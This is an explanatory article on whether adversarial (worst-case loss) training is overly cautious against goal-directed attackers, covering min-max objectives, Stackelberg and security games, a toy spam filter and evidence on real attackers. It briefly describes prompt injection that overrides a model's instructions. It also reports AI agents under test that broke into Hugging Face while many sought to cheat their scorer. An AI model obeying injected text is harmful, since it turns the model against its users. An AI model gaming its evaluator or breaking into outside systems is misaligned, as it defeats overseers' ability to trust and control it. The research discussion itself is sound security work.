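# Is worst-case loss training too cautious when attackers have goals of their own?

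## What does worst-case loss training assume about the attacker?

Worst-case loss training prepares a machine-learning model for an attacker who tampers with its inputs. The defender, who trains and deploys the model, trains it on the most damaging inputs the attacker could produce. The attacker might be a spammer who rewords a message to get it past a filter, or someone who puts stickers on a road sign that a car's camera has to read. The usual form of the method is adversarial training, one of the most effective defences known for image classifiers. It assumes the attacker's only aim is to make the model do badly. Most real attackers want something narrower, so some researchers think the method is more cautious than it needs to be.

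A classifier assigns an input, such as a photograph, one of $K$ labels. A neural network does this by scoring each label and choosing the one with the highest score. To train the network, the defender needs a loss, which is a number that measures how wrong an answer is. The simplest is the 0-1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for the right one, so its average over many inputs is the error rate. But training follows the slope of the loss, and the 0-1 loss has no useful slope because it jumps between 0 and 1. Defenders therefore use a smooth substitute, usually the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the right label. Ordinary training adjusts the network's parameters, written $\theta$, until the average loss on the training examples is small.

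A network trained like this can be very accurate and still very easy to fool. An adversarial example is an input designed to make the model err, typically an ordinary input with changes too small for a person to notice. *Adversaries with Incentives* (Ehrenberg, Ganz and Rosenfeld, 2024) gives an example from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. An ordinarily trained network labelled 93.1% of the test pictures correctly, but its accuracy fell to 0.0% when an attacker could make small changes to the pixels.

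The 93.1% is the network's clean accuracy, the share of unaltered inputs that it labels correctly. The 0.0% is its adversarial accuracy. Gao, Liu and Yu (2022), in *Achieve Optimal Adversarial Accuracy for Adversarial Deep Learning using Stackelberg Game*, define this as the probability that the model labels a random input correctly under every change the attacker is allowed to make. A single successful change therefore makes an input count as an error. Experimenters can only try some of the changes, so the adversarial accuracy they measure is an upper limit on the true value.

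### The objective and the training loop

Most later work starts from the objective that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote down. For each input $x$ with correct label $y$ they fix a perturbation set $S$, which contains the changes $\delta$ that the attacker may make. Then they look for parameters that solve

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big].$$

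The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem of finding, for a given model and input, the allowed change that makes the loss $L$ as large as possible. The expectation averages that loss over inputs, and the outer minimum is the defender's problem of choosing the model with the smallest average, which is the min-max value. Mądry and colleagues trace formulas of this shape to the statistician Abraham Wald, who was writing in the 1930s and 1940s. For images, $S$ is usually a box, meaning that the attacker may change every pixel by up to $\varepsilon$. On CIFAR-10, where pixel values run from 0 to 255, Mądry and colleagues set $\varepsilon = 8$.

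Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so adversarial training approximates it. One round goes as follows. The defender takes a batch of training images and moves each to a random point inside its box. Next comes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels (ordinary training uses the gradient with respect to the parameters), which tells the defender, for each pixel, whether making it brighter or darker would raise the loss. The defender shifts every pixel by a fixed step $\alpha$ in the harmful direction and pulls back any pixel that has left the box:

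$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big),$$

where $\Pi$ stands for the pulling back. This is projected gradient descent, run uphill. On CIFAR-10 Mądry and colleagues took seven steps of size 2, which could carry a pixel 14 units from its start, so the limit of 8 does bind. Finally the defender makes one ordinary training update, which changes $\theta$ so as to lower the loss on the altered images with their original labels. Then the next batch comes in, and the attack starts afresh against the slightly changed model.

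Danskin's theorem says that an update computed at the true inner maximum also lowers the worst-case loss, but its conditions fail for real networks and the seven steps find only an approximate maximum, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that this works. The evidence from Mądry and colleagues is mostly experimental. They restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and the losses it reached were all close together. A much worse attack would therefore be hard to find by gradients, but it could still exist.

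Their trained network had a clean accuracy of 87.3% and an accuracy of 45.8% under a 20-step attack, which they called far from satisfactory. The same architecture reached 95.2% on clean images with ordinary training, so adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by about eight points. The loss was larger for the smaller network in Ehrenberg and colleagues' experiments, where adversarial training lowered clean accuracy from 93.1% to 79.8% and gave an adversarial accuracy of 45.5%. The complaint that worst-case training is too cautious is largely about this loss of clean accuracy.

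### What the attacker can do, and what it wants

The objective contains two separate assumptions about the attacker. The perturbation set $S$ defines what the attacker can do, and the maximum over $L$ means that the attacker wants to maximise the same loss the defender is trying to minimise. The set-up doesn't require the second assumption, since one could keep $S$ unchanged and let the attacker maximise something else.

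Security researchers routinely make this separation. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, require every proposed defence to come with a threat model, a statement of the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. Their example of a narrow goal comes from malware detection, where a defender may care only about malicious programs that pass as harmless, not about harmless programs that trigger the alarm. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey that covers attacks on AI systems acting in the physical world, advises against directly comparing success rates for attacks with different objectives, because they measure different risks.

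The last part of a threat model is what the attacker knows. In the training objective, the maximization over $\delta$ sits inside the minimization over $\theta$, so the attacker picks $\delta$ with complete knowledge of the model. Carlini and colleagues justify this assumption with Kerckhoffs' principle, the rule in cryptography that a defence should hold even if the enemy knows how it works.

All of these assumptions can be disputed. Carlini and colleagues concede that small pixel changes are a poor match for real threats; a malware author can rewrite as much of a program as he likes, so long as it still does its damage. But a poorly chosen $S$ can make training too lax as easily as too strict, which is a separate issue. Here $S$ and the attacker's knowledge stay fixed, and only the attacker's goals are in question.

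### Games, utilities and one road sign

A game is zero-sum if one side's gain is always the other's equal loss, and general-sum if gains and losses need not match. Adversarial training is zero-sum because the attacker maximizes the same loss $L$ that the defender minimizes. It is also a Stackelberg game, in which one side (the leader) commits first and the other (the follower) sees that choice and responds. Gao and colleagues prove that this game has an equilibrium when the network's parameters are bounded and the loss is continuous, and that the defender's equilibrium strategy solves the adversarial training problem.

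If the game is zero-sum, worst-case loss training is the right choice, at least in theory. *Machine Learning Techniques for Stackelberg Security Games* (2016), a survey of games in which a defender spreads limited resources over several targets, states that the leader's best commitment in a zero-sum game is the same as the min-max strategy. But those security games usually give the defender and attacker separate payoffs, and then the two strategies can differ. Training for the worst case may therefore produce a different model than training for the attacker one actually faces.

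To describe an attacker with a goal of its own, one writes down an attacker utility $u(y,\hat y)$, the amount the attacker gains when an input whose true label is $y$ receives the label $\hat y$. With $K$ labels this is a table of $K \times K$ numbers. In Ehrenberg and colleagues' formulation the attacker then chooses

$$\delta_u = \arg\max_{\delta\in S}\ u\big(y, f(x+\delta)\big),$$

where $f$ is the classifier, and the defender suffers whatever loss results. The loss-maximising attacker of the standard objective is the special case in which every wrong label is worth 1 and the right label 0. A goal-directed attacker can have any other table. (Strategic training, the alternative that Ehrenberg and colleagues propose, amounts to training against $\delta_u$ in place of the worst case.)

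An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier makes any mistake, $f(x') \neq y$, where $x'$ is the altered input and $y$ is the correct label. A targeted attack succeeds only if $f(x') = y^*$ for a label $y^*$ that the attacker chose. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, carried out a targeted attack by putting black and white stickers that look like graffiti on a real stop sign. They designed the stickers to make a classifier read the sign as Speed Limit 45, and it did so in every image taken in the laboratory and in 84.8% of the video frames taken from a moving car.

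GTSRB, a data set of German road signs that Ehrenberg and colleagues also use, has 43 classes, so a stop sign has 42 wrong labels. A loss-maximising attacker accepts any of them. An attacker who wants one particular sign has a single 1 in that row of its table and zeros everywhere else. Suppose stickers can make the model read "stop" as "yield" but never as the sign the attacker wants. The standard objective counts this stop sign as a failure, and training keeps trying to fix it, even though this attacker has no reason to use the stickers. A "yield" reading would hurt the defender without benefiting the attacker, which cannot happen in a zero-sum game.

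The example has its limits. Carlini and colleagues remark that real attackers may have little financial reason to harm self-driving cars. The attacks also often fail on commercial cars. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested published sign-hiding methods on four commercial car models, and 28 of 30 test combinations had no effect. One likely reason is that the cars' software keeps a sign in memory once it has detected it. An attacker who wants to hide a sign therefore has to succeed at every moment when the car might detect it, whereas one success is enough to make the car detect a sign that isn't there. The danger to the defender depends heavily on which of these goals the attacker has, since Wang and colleagues calculate that their success rates can differ by more than 93 percentage points.

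The same terms apply to language models. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) describes a training method in which one model writes attacks and another learns to withstand them, each with its own reward. The game is zero-sum only if the attacker's reward is exactly the negative of the defender's.

*Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Latorre and colleagues, 2023) uses "non-zero-sum" in a different sense, since its attacker still wants any error. Robey and colleagues object instead to the smooth substitute for the 0-1 loss. Suppose there are ten labels, and one allowed change gives the right label probability 0.11, another label 0.09 and the remaining eight 0.10 each. The model still answers correctly, but the cross-entropy is about 2.2. A second change gives the right label 0.49 and one wrong label 0.51, so the model answers incorrectly,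 but the cross-entropy is only about 0.7. An attacker who maximises cross-entropy picks the first change and misses the error. Robey and colleagues fix this optimisation problem by giving the attacker and defender different formulas to optimise.

### The claim, and the thought against it

The criticism that worst-case training is too cautious predates modern adversarial training. In *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems*, Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2012) pointed out that a fraudster who wants to make money from stolen account details does not have the exact opposite goal to an email provider. They called it "overly pessimistic" to assume that the fraudster will do the greatest possible damage. They also thought the leader-follower model somewhat pessimistic, because it assumes the attacker knows the filter, and email providers don't publish full descriptions of their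 filters. Ehrenberg and colleagues criticize adversarial training itself, which they say results in "unnecessarily conservative training".

They reason that resisting errors uses some of a model's capacity. In an extreme case, Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against a strong attack, and the networks ended up giving every input the same label, although ordinary training of the same networks produced accurate classifiers. If a model's capacity is limited, defending a stop sign against 41 confusions that nobody wants may weaken its defence against the one that somebody does want, and lower clean accuracy as well. Worst-case training may therefore sacrifice more accuracy and robustness than it should if nobody wants most of the errors it defends against. This is an empirical claim that could be false. Perhaps a model that resists one confusion can resist most of the others with little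 extra capacity, in which case leaving them out of the training would gain little.

A small worst-case loss guarantees that no allowed attack will fool the model, whatever the attacker's goals, and the same guarantee covers accidents. Because motives are hard to know and can change once the model is in use, a guarantee that doesn't depend on them may well be worth the extra caution.

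## What does the min-max value guarantee when the attacker wants something else?

The min-max value is an upper bound on the loss of the model trained on worst-case loss, whatever the attacker wants. It doesn't show whether a different model would have done better against the actual attacker. A short proof shows that these are separate questions.

### Two inequalities and two gaps

Write $L(\theta,a)$ for the defender's average loss when it uses the model $\theta$ and the attacker responds with $a$. Here $a$ is a complete plan of attack, with one allowed change for every input. For each model the attacker has a set $B(\theta)$ of best responses, meaning the plans that give it the most utility. There are often several, and some may hurt the defender much more than others. The cautious convention is to assume that the attacker picks whichever of them hurts most, which Bai, Jin and colleagues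 (2021), in *Sample-Efficient Learning of Stackelberg Equilibria in General-Sum Games*, call pessimistic tie-breaking. Each model then has two losses:

$$\ell(\theta)=\max_{a\in B(\theta)} L(\theta,a)\qquad\text{and}\qquad W(\theta)=\max_{a} L(\theta,a).$$

The loss from the actual attacker is $\ell$, and the loss from a loss-maximising attacker is $W$. Let $\theta_w$ be the worst-case model, the one with the smallest $W$. Its worst-case loss $W(\theta_w)$ is the min-max value, and

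$$\min_{\theta}\,\ell(\theta)\ \le\ \ell(\theta_w)\ \le\ W(\theta_w).$$

The left-hand inequality holds because a minimum over all models can't be larger than the value at one of them. The right-hand inequality holds because $B(\theta_w)$ contains only allowed attacks, so the largest loss within it can't exceed the largest loss from any allowed attack. (In some games no model quite reaches the minimum on the left, but models can come as close to it as one likes, and the argument still works.)

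The slack in the guarantee is $W(\theta_w)-\ell(\theta_w)$, the amount by which the worst-case model's loss against this attacker falls below the guaranteed bound. The defender's extra loss from using the worst-case model instead of the best model for this attacker is $\ell(\theta_w)-\min_\theta \ell(\theta)$.

Slack alone does not make the trained model a bad choice. If the worst-case model is also the best model for the actual attacker, the defender has overestimated the loss but still chosen the right model. The overestimate could do harm if someone used it for another decision, such as whether to launch the product at all. But a criticism of the trained model has to show that another model would do better against the actual attacker, not only that the worst-case figure is too pessimistic.

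The right-hand inequality holds for any attacker, even an irrational one. Ehrenberg and colleagues express this by rewriting adversarial training as training against the worst of all utility functions with values between 0 and 1. They also show that, if the attacker gains nothing from a correct label, the lowest achievable clean error is at most the lowest achievable error against a goal-directed attacker, which is at most the min-max value. These three values come from three models, each the best for its own conditions, so the comparison leaves out $\ell(\theta_w)$, the loss of the worst-case model against the actual attacker. Without that loss, one can't tell how much of the gap between the last two values is slack in the guarantee and how much is extra loss from training for the worst case.

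The min-max value also depends on attacks that nobody would make. *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* (2016) studies two-player games in which each player has its own payoff table, including the case where the opponent gains an option that is always worse for it than some other option. A rational opponent never uses this option, but adding it may lower the payoff that the player can guarantee. It doesn't change the player's payoff from committing first against a rational opponent. Similarly, adding a pointless attack to the perturbation set can raise the min-max loss.

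Because losses can't be negative, the two gaps together can't exceed the min-max value. A defender whose worst-case error is 2% can lose at most two percentage points by choosing the wrong model. Image classifiers have much higher worst-case error. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network still misclassified more than half of the attacked pictures, so both gaps could be large.

All of this concerns exact maxima, but experimenters only have approximate ones. In one of Ehrenberg and colleagues' tests, an ordinarily trained road-sign network was right 15.4% of the time when the attacker wanted any error, but only 5.8% when the attacker wanted each sign mistaken for another of the same type. This couldn't happen with exact attacks, since every success for the narrower attacker is also an error. The search for any error had missed many. So a measured worst-case figure isn't strictly a guarantee,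 even against attackers with narrower goals.

### A spam filter with one threshold

A toy spam filter has both gaps. The example is invented, and its numbers are original calculations, not results from a published experiment.

The filter gives each message a score and blocks everything above a threshold. Scores for legitimate mail are normally distributed with mean −2 and standard deviation 1. Scores for spam are normally distributed with mean 2 and the same standard deviation. The two kinds of mail are equally common. Rewording a message can shift its score by up to 1 in either direction.

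A loss-maximising attacker pushes legitimate mail up by 1 and spam down by 1, so the means become −1 and 1. The two kinds of mail are equally common and follow bell curves of the same width, so the best threshold is halfway between the means, at 0. A message is misclassified if it falls more than one standard deviation from its own mean towards the other. The probability of this is 0.159, which is the min-max value.

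Real spammers only want their own messages delivered, so they shift spam down to a mean of 1 and leave legitimate mail at −2. The threshold of 0 now blocks 2.3% of legitimate mail and lets through 15.9% of spam, for an average error of 0.091. The defender can reduce this error by lowering the threshold, because spam is about 4.5 times as common as legitimate mail among messages that score close to 0. The average error keeps falling until the threshold reaches −0.5, halfway between the new means, where both kinds of error have probability 0.067.

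| What happens to the messages | Error with threshold 0 | Error with threshold −0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Spam shifts down and legitimate mail shifts up | 0.159 | 0.188 |
| Only spam shifts | 0.091 | 0.067 |
| Nothing shifts | 0.023 | 0.037 |

Against real spammers, the worst-case choice has an error of 0.091. This is 0.068 below the min-max value of 0.159 (the slack) and 0.024 above the best achievable error of 0.067. Most of the gap between the min-max value and the best achievable error is therefore harmless pessimism in the guarantee, but about a quarter of it is extra error caused by the worst-case choice.

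If nobody attacks, the threshold of 0 is the best one available, so making the worst-case choice adds no error. The min-max value of 0.159 is seven times the actual error of 0.023, but this gap is only slack in the guarantee.

Ordinary training would also choose the threshold of 0, because the unaltered scores are symmetric around it. So worst-case training loses no clean accuracy in this example, but it still produces the wrong filter for real spammers. The right filter for them has a clean error of 0.037 instead of 0.023. A defender therefore can't judge the harm from the worst-case choice by the loss of clean accuracy, because the model that suits the actual attacker can have higher, lower or the same clean accuracy.

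The lower threshold of −0.5 does worse than the worst-case filter if someone pushes legitimate mail upwards, such as a rival who wants a shop's order confirmations to end up in the spam folder. Its error rate is then 0.188, which is 0.029 higher than the worst-case filter's. Which filter is the better choice depends on how probable such an attack is.

Even here, the result depends on how ties are broken. A spammer neither gains nor loses by tampering with other people's mail, so pessimistic tie-breaking would have him tamper with it, and the best threshold would again be 0. The middle row of the table assumes that tampering takes some small effort, so he leaves legitimate mail alone. Ehrenberg and colleagues need a similar assumption. They treat the case without attacks as an attacker whose utility is always zero, so they have to stipulate that this attacker leaves the input unchanged.

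### When the gaps vanish

In a zero-sum game, the attacker's best response to any model is whatever hurts the defender most. So $\ell(\theta)=W(\theta)$ for every model, which means there is no slack and the defender loses nothing by training on worst-case loss. The same is true in strictly competitive games, the best-known wider class, where payoffs don't have to sum to zero. Adler, Daskalakis and Papadimitriou, in *A Note on Strictly Competitive Games*, define these as games in which any change of strategies either leaves both expected payoffs the same or raises one and lowers the other. The strategies can be mixed, meaning a player may choose at random with fixed probabilities.

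Some of the literature treats strictly competitive games as a real generalisation of zero-sum games. The game theorist Robert Aumann and some textbooks claim instead that they are only zero-sum games in different units, but give no proof. Adler and colleagues prove them right. In the notation used here, the attacker's utility in such a game must have the form

$$u=\lambda L+\mu,\qquad \lambda>0,$$

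where $\lambda$ and $\mu$ are constants. The attacker may count in dollars while the defender counts errors, but every extra unit of loss has to be worth the same amount to the attacker. Few spammers fit that description, since a wrongly blocked invoice earns them nothing.

Applying the definition only to strategies without randomness widens the class. Adler and colleagues say that this version is "of no interest", but it matters here because defenders usually deploy one fixed model. An attacker whose utility is the square of the defender's loss still chooses the worst case against a fixed model, so both gaps are zero. It may not do so if the defender chooses at random between two models. For example, if the models are equally likely, one attack might cause a loss of 0 or 4 depending on the model, while a second causes a loss of 2.5 either way. The second attack is worse for the defender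 because its expected loss is 2.5 rather than 2, but the attacker prefers the first because its expected squared loss is 8 rather than 6.25.

With a fixed model, only the attacker's ranking of its own options matters. If no switch that benefits the attacker also benefits the defender, the attacker's favourite attack is also a worst-case attack. Security problems often violate this condition. In *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2011) give an example in which both sides may be better off when the attacker switches from a heavily defended, very sensitive target to an undefended one that matters little to the defender.

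The condition can also hold in a game that is not zero-sum. *Nonzero-sum Adversarial Hypothesis Testing Games* (Yasodharan and Loiseau, 2019) studies a defender who sees a series of random samples and must decide whether they come from an attacker or a normal user. The attacker wants to go undetected. It chooses the distribution of its samples from a permitted set, and some distributions may carry a larger penalty for it than others. The defender loses from both missed attacks and false alarms. False alarms make the game non-zero-sum, but for any given decision rule the attacker can't affect how many there are. If no distribution carries a penalty, the attacker therefore chooses the one hardest to detect, and the problem is the same as classical worst-case testing.

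That changes when the attacker prefers some distributions to others. In one of Yasodharan and Loiseau's numerical examples, normal users toss a fair coin, and the attacker tosses a coin that lands heads with a probability anywhere from 0.6 to 0.9. Detection aside, the attacker most prefers the 0.9 coin, which is also the easiest to detect. When both sides play their best against each other, the defender's error falls with the number of tosses $n$ roughly as $e^{-0.032n}$. If the attacker always used the 0.6 coin, which is the hardest to detect, the error would fall more slowly, at about $e^{-0.005n}$, according to the standard formula for telling two coins apart. A defender who planned for that coin would expect to need about six times as many tosses as it actually needs.

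Yasodharan and Loiseau prove that if one distribution has a lower cost to the attacker than all the others, and the normal distribution is far enough from the permitted set, the attacker's choice approaches the lowest-cost distribution as $n$ grows. The error then falls as fast as it would if the defender had known from the start that the attacker would use that distribution. The coin example doesn't meet the distance condition, so its rate of 0.032 is well below the 0.111 that the lowest-cost coin would give.

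### No upper limit

If the attacker's best response is the worst case for $\theta_w$ but not for other models, the slack is zero, but $\theta_w$ may still have a much higher loss than another model would. Each cell in this table gives the defender's loss and then the attacker's gain, and $M$ is any positive number.

| | Attack 1 | Attack 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | $M$, 0 | $M$, 1 |
| Model B | $M+1$, 0 | 0, 1 |

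Worst-case training chooses model A because it never loses more than $M$, while model B could lose $M+1$ under attack 1. But the attacker gains only from attack 2 and always uses it. Model A then loses $M$, the most the guarantee allows, while model B would have lost nothing. The worst-case choice therefore increases the loss by $M$, which can be arbitrarily large. Choosing at random between the models doesn't help a worst-case defender, because any chance of using model B raises the expected loss from attack 1 above $M$.

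Slack has no upper limit either. If model A's loss under attack 2 were 0 instead of $M$, the worst-case choice would add no loss and the slack would be $M$. An error rate can't exceed 1, but the worst-case choice can raise it by nearly that much. If model A errs 99% of the time under either attack, and model B always errs under attack 1 and never under attack 2, the worst-case choice is A, whose error rate under attack 2 is 0.99 higher than B's.

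These numbers are contrived, and the gains that Ehrenberg and colleagues measured on image classifiers are much smaller. But the table shows that a defender can't justify a worst-case model's caution by finding that real attacks do about as much damage as the min-max value. This is a common check, and Model A would pass it perfectly.

### Three rules for the defender

Worst-case training follows one of three rules that a defender might use:

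- The worst-case rule chooses the model with the smallest $W$, which secures the defender against its own worst outcome.
- The spoiling rule chooses the model that leaves the attacker with the least utility.
- The commitment rule chooses the model with the smallest $\ell$, which is the best one once the attacker has seen it and responded.

For the toy spam filter, the worst-case rule sets the threshold at 0, and the commitment rule sets it at −0.5. The spoiling rule aims to frustrate the attacker, which is a poor aim here because the defender also has mail to deliver. Since the spammer only wants delivery, the rule blocks every message, and the error is 0.5.

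The rules are easy to confuse because they coincide in zero-sum games, which mathematicians studied first. *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* recounts that Émile Borel and John von Neumann approached these games in the 1920s by looking for the strategy with the best worst-case outcome for a player. This approach treats the opponent as out to destroy the player, an assumption the paper calls unreasonable in other games.

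If the attacker can't see the defender's choice, game theorists usually look for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies that are best replies to each other. Committing first to a strategy that the attacker can see is generally an advantage. *Leadership games with convex strategy sets* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2010) proves that, as a set, the leader's equilibrium payoffs are at least as high as its Nash equilibrium payoffs, because the leader can always commit to its Nash strategy and may find something better. A Nash payoff can't be lower than the payoff the worst-case rule guarantees. Leaving aside complications with ties, optimal commitment therefore gives the defender at least as much as either a Nash equilibrium or the guarantee.

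Korzhyk and colleagues work out how the rules are related when guards protect a set of targets, as police do at Los Angeles International Airport. The defender randomises its patrols, and the attacker chooses one target. The paper assumes that guarding the attacked target always helps the defender and hurts the attacker.

One of their examples has three targets and one guard. The attacker gains 1 at any unguarded target and nothing if the guard catches it. The defender gains 1, 2 or 3 for catching the attacker at the first, second or third target, and nothing otherwise. Under the worst-case rule, the defender guards the targets with probabilities 6/11, 3/11 and 2/11, and so expects 6/11 whichever target is attacked. The attacker picks the third target because it has the least protection, and the defender gets 3 × 2/11 = 6/11, exactly the guaranteed amount.

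The spoiling rule guards each target a third of the time. The commitment rule does almost the same, but it guards the third target very slightly less, so that the attacker goes there. The defender then catches the attacker nearly a third of the time and gains 3 when it does, for an expected payoff of almost 1. The worst-case rule's expected payoff is lower by about 5/11, or 0.45. The small difference in protection is needed only because ties are assumed to break against the defender. With equal protection, the attacker could just as well attack the first target, and the defender would get 1/3, less than under the worst-case rule.

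Korzhyk and colleagues' proofs explain why the spoiling and commitment rules agree so closely. In these games, the spoiling strategies are exactly the defender's Nash strategies. Every optimal commitment is also a spoiling strategy, provided a guard who can cover a group of targets can also cover any part of that group. (They break ties in the defender's favour.) If an optimal commitment left the attacker with more than the minimum, the defender could give a little more protection to each of the attacker's favourite targets and less to the others. The attacker would still choose one of the favourites, and the defender would do better there, so the original commitment couldn't have been optimal.

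Airport checkpoints satisfy the condition because each one covers a single target. Air marshals don't, because they have to fly complete tours. Korzhyk and colleagues give an example in which one marshal can fly either a tour that protects targets 1 and 2 or a tour that protects two targets the attacker never wants. The first two targets have these payoffs:

| | Defender, if guarded | Defender, if unguarded | Attacker, if guarded | Attacker, if unguarded |
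|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target 1 | 10 | 9 | 2 | 5 |
| Target 2 | −2 | −3 | 3 | 4 |

The spoiling rule and the worst-case rule both put the marshal on the tour with targets 1 and 2 every time. The attacker then prefers target 2, and the defender gets −2. Under the commitment rule, the marshal flies that tour only half the time. This makes both targets worth 3.5 to the attacker, and slightly less protection makes the attacker prefer target 1, where the defender gets about 9.5. Leaving both targets less protected helps the defender because it draws the attack to target 1, where it does no harm. Korzhyk and colleagues point out that the difference in payoffs can be arbitrarily large.

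Classifiers are even further from the games in which the theorems hold. In those games, a guard at one target leaves the others less protected but never harms the target it protects, whereas a stricter spam filter blocks legitimate mail. So there is no general reason to expect the spoiling and commitment rules to agree for a classifier, and defenders who depart from the worst-case rule have to be clear about which of the two they are adopting.

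Both alternatives also require knowledge of the attacker's utility, which the worst-case rule doesn't use. Korzhyk and colleagues cite the risk analyst Vicki Bier's observation that a terrorist may care about the cost of an attack or its propaganda value, factors that may hardly matter to the defender. Small mistakes about the attacker's utility can lead to large losses for the defender. Bai and colleagues explain that in a zero-sum game, two responses that are almost equally good for the follower are also almost equally good for the leader, but in a general-sum game the leader's payoffs from them may be far apart.

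They use this to derive a limit on what a leader can learn from experience. For any number of noisy observations, and any method of learning from them, there is a game with two actions per side in which the method has at least a one-in-three chance of choosing an action that falls short of the best one by at least half the range of payoffs. The difficulty disappears if the follower's best response always beats its second-best by a clear margin. A rough idea of the attacker's utility can therefore be enough, but only if the attacker clearly prefers one attack to the others.

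## What do attackers of machine-learning systems want?

The complaint that worst-case training is too cautious assumes that hardly anyone attacks a model just to make it fail. The evidence on spam, phishing and malware mostly supports this. But some attackers do want a model to fail in any way it can, and most studies of real attackers would have had trouble finding them.

### Objectives in the NIST taxonomy

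*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the official taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sorts attacks by the attacker's objective. An availability attack keeps other users from getting timely and reliable service. An integrity attack makes the system produce outputs that suit the attacker. A privacy attack extracts information about the model or its training data. For generative AI, which includes language models, the taxonomy adds misuse, in which the attacker gets around developers' restrictions on harmful uses.

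In privacy attacks and misuse, the attacker's goal is very different from maximising the model's loss. A thief who copies a model gains nothing when the original gives wrong answers. Someone who asks a language model how to make a poison needs correct instructions, so he wants the model to perform well on his request.

Attackers who target availability come closest to maximising loss, since almost any error helps make a service unusable if it happens often enough. But worst-case training defends a finished model against altered inputs, and for classifiers Vassilev and colleagues classify those attacks, which they call evasion, as attacks on integrity. In their availability attacks on classifiers, the attacker either corrupts the training data or the model itself (poisoning) or sends inputs that use up the system's time and energy. Adversarial training isn't designed to stop either kind of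 attack. So a defender can have good reason to fear an attacker who maximises loss and still get little help from worst-case training.

Language models differ in that an altered input can also be an availability attack. Vassilev and colleagues list prompt injection under all four objectives. In a prompt injection, the attacker writes text that overrides the model's instructions. In the indirect form, he hides the text in something the model reads for someone else, such as a web page. An attacker could use prompt injection to make an assistant refuse harmless requests. A defence that makes the model more reluctant to answer doesn't help against this attacker, though it does help against the one who asks about poison and wants fewer refusals.

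The goals of integrity attacks range from causing one chosen error to causing any error at all. Finding out which of these goals attackers have requires looking at actual cases.

### Attackers with something to gain

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, complained that papers on defences rarely described a believable attacker, and collected examples of believable ones. The table gives five. The last column follows from the goals the paper describes but isn't in the paper itself.

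| Attacker | What counts as success | Errors that are no use to the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Pirate streaming a pay-per-view boxing match | The copyright detector misses the stream | Legal videos get blocked |
| Malware author | The program passes as harmless | Harmless programs set off the alarm |
| Thief with a stolen phone | The phone takes his face for the owner's | The phone rejects its owner |
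| Group banned from a building | The camera fails to recognise one of them | The camera mistakes other visitors for them |
| User of the "Not Hotdog" app | The app is wrong about any photo | None |

Gilmer and colleagues call the pirate's attack untargeted because any error on his stream will do. A detector has only two labels, so there is only one way to be wrong about a pirated stream. Unlike a loss-maximiser, the pirate doesn't care how the detector treats other people's videos. In the utility table from earlier, his row for pirated streams is the same as a loss-maximiser's, and his row for legal videos is all zeros. For any two-label detector, the two attackers differ only in that the loss-maximiser also gains from false alarms.

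Gilmer and colleagues admit that these are sketches. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) examines the records of a commercial phishing detector, which gave uncertain results for 9,174 web pages in July 2022. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed about 4,600 of these pages to find 100 that somebody might have altered to fool the detector. The tricks were simple. The company's name was in a different style on 25 pages, 23 had a blurry logo, and 20 had a cropped image. Apruzzese and colleagues doubt that any of this involved gradients, though they concede that they can't be certain without asking the attackers.

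The title of their paper is about methods, and an attacker who works by guesswork could still want to cause any error he can. A more serious weakness of the study as evidence about goals is that all 100 pages are phishing pages, whose makers naturally want them to get through. Anyone trying to get a bank's real login page blocked would not be in the sample.

Apruzzese and colleagues also searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures. Of its more than 1,600 reports, two matched "evasion" and six matched "adversarial machine learning". Attacks of this kind may be rare, or victims may seldom notice or report them. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on systems that detect network intrusions, still says there is no concrete evidence that a real intruder has used gradients, but it takes this claim from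 earlier work by Apruzzese and others, so it adds little independent support.

Researchers have good information about what phishers want, but they usually measure the downsides of caution on image classifiers, where it is much less clear who the attackers are. Apruzzese and colleagues found 88 papers on attacks and defences at the leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Of these, 63% ran their experiments on images and only 5% dealt with malware, phishing or intrusion detection.

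*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, by Raff, Benaroch and Farris, reviews eight attacks that others had described as practical or real. In one, researchers took strings from the list of trusted programs inside Cylance, an antivirus product, and added them to malicious files, which Cylance then classified as harmless. The attack required detailed knowledge of the product, but its goal was as narrow as the phishers'. An attacker can therefore know as much as worst-case training assumes without having the goal it assumes, which is to maximize the model's loss.

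Attackers don't have to be human. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data sets. The agents' task was to exploit flaws in other software, and many of them were looking for ways to cheat the program that scored them. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the attack seemed to be mainly about understanding how the scorer worked, not stealing the answers. This is a tentative reading of a huge number of transcripts, and AI tools that METR calls often unreliable did much of the reading. If it is right, the goal was narrow, but Hugging Face could hardly have guessed it in advance. A defender can therefore be fairly sure that an attacker has some specific aim and still be unable to write down the attacker's utility.

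### Attackers who want any failure

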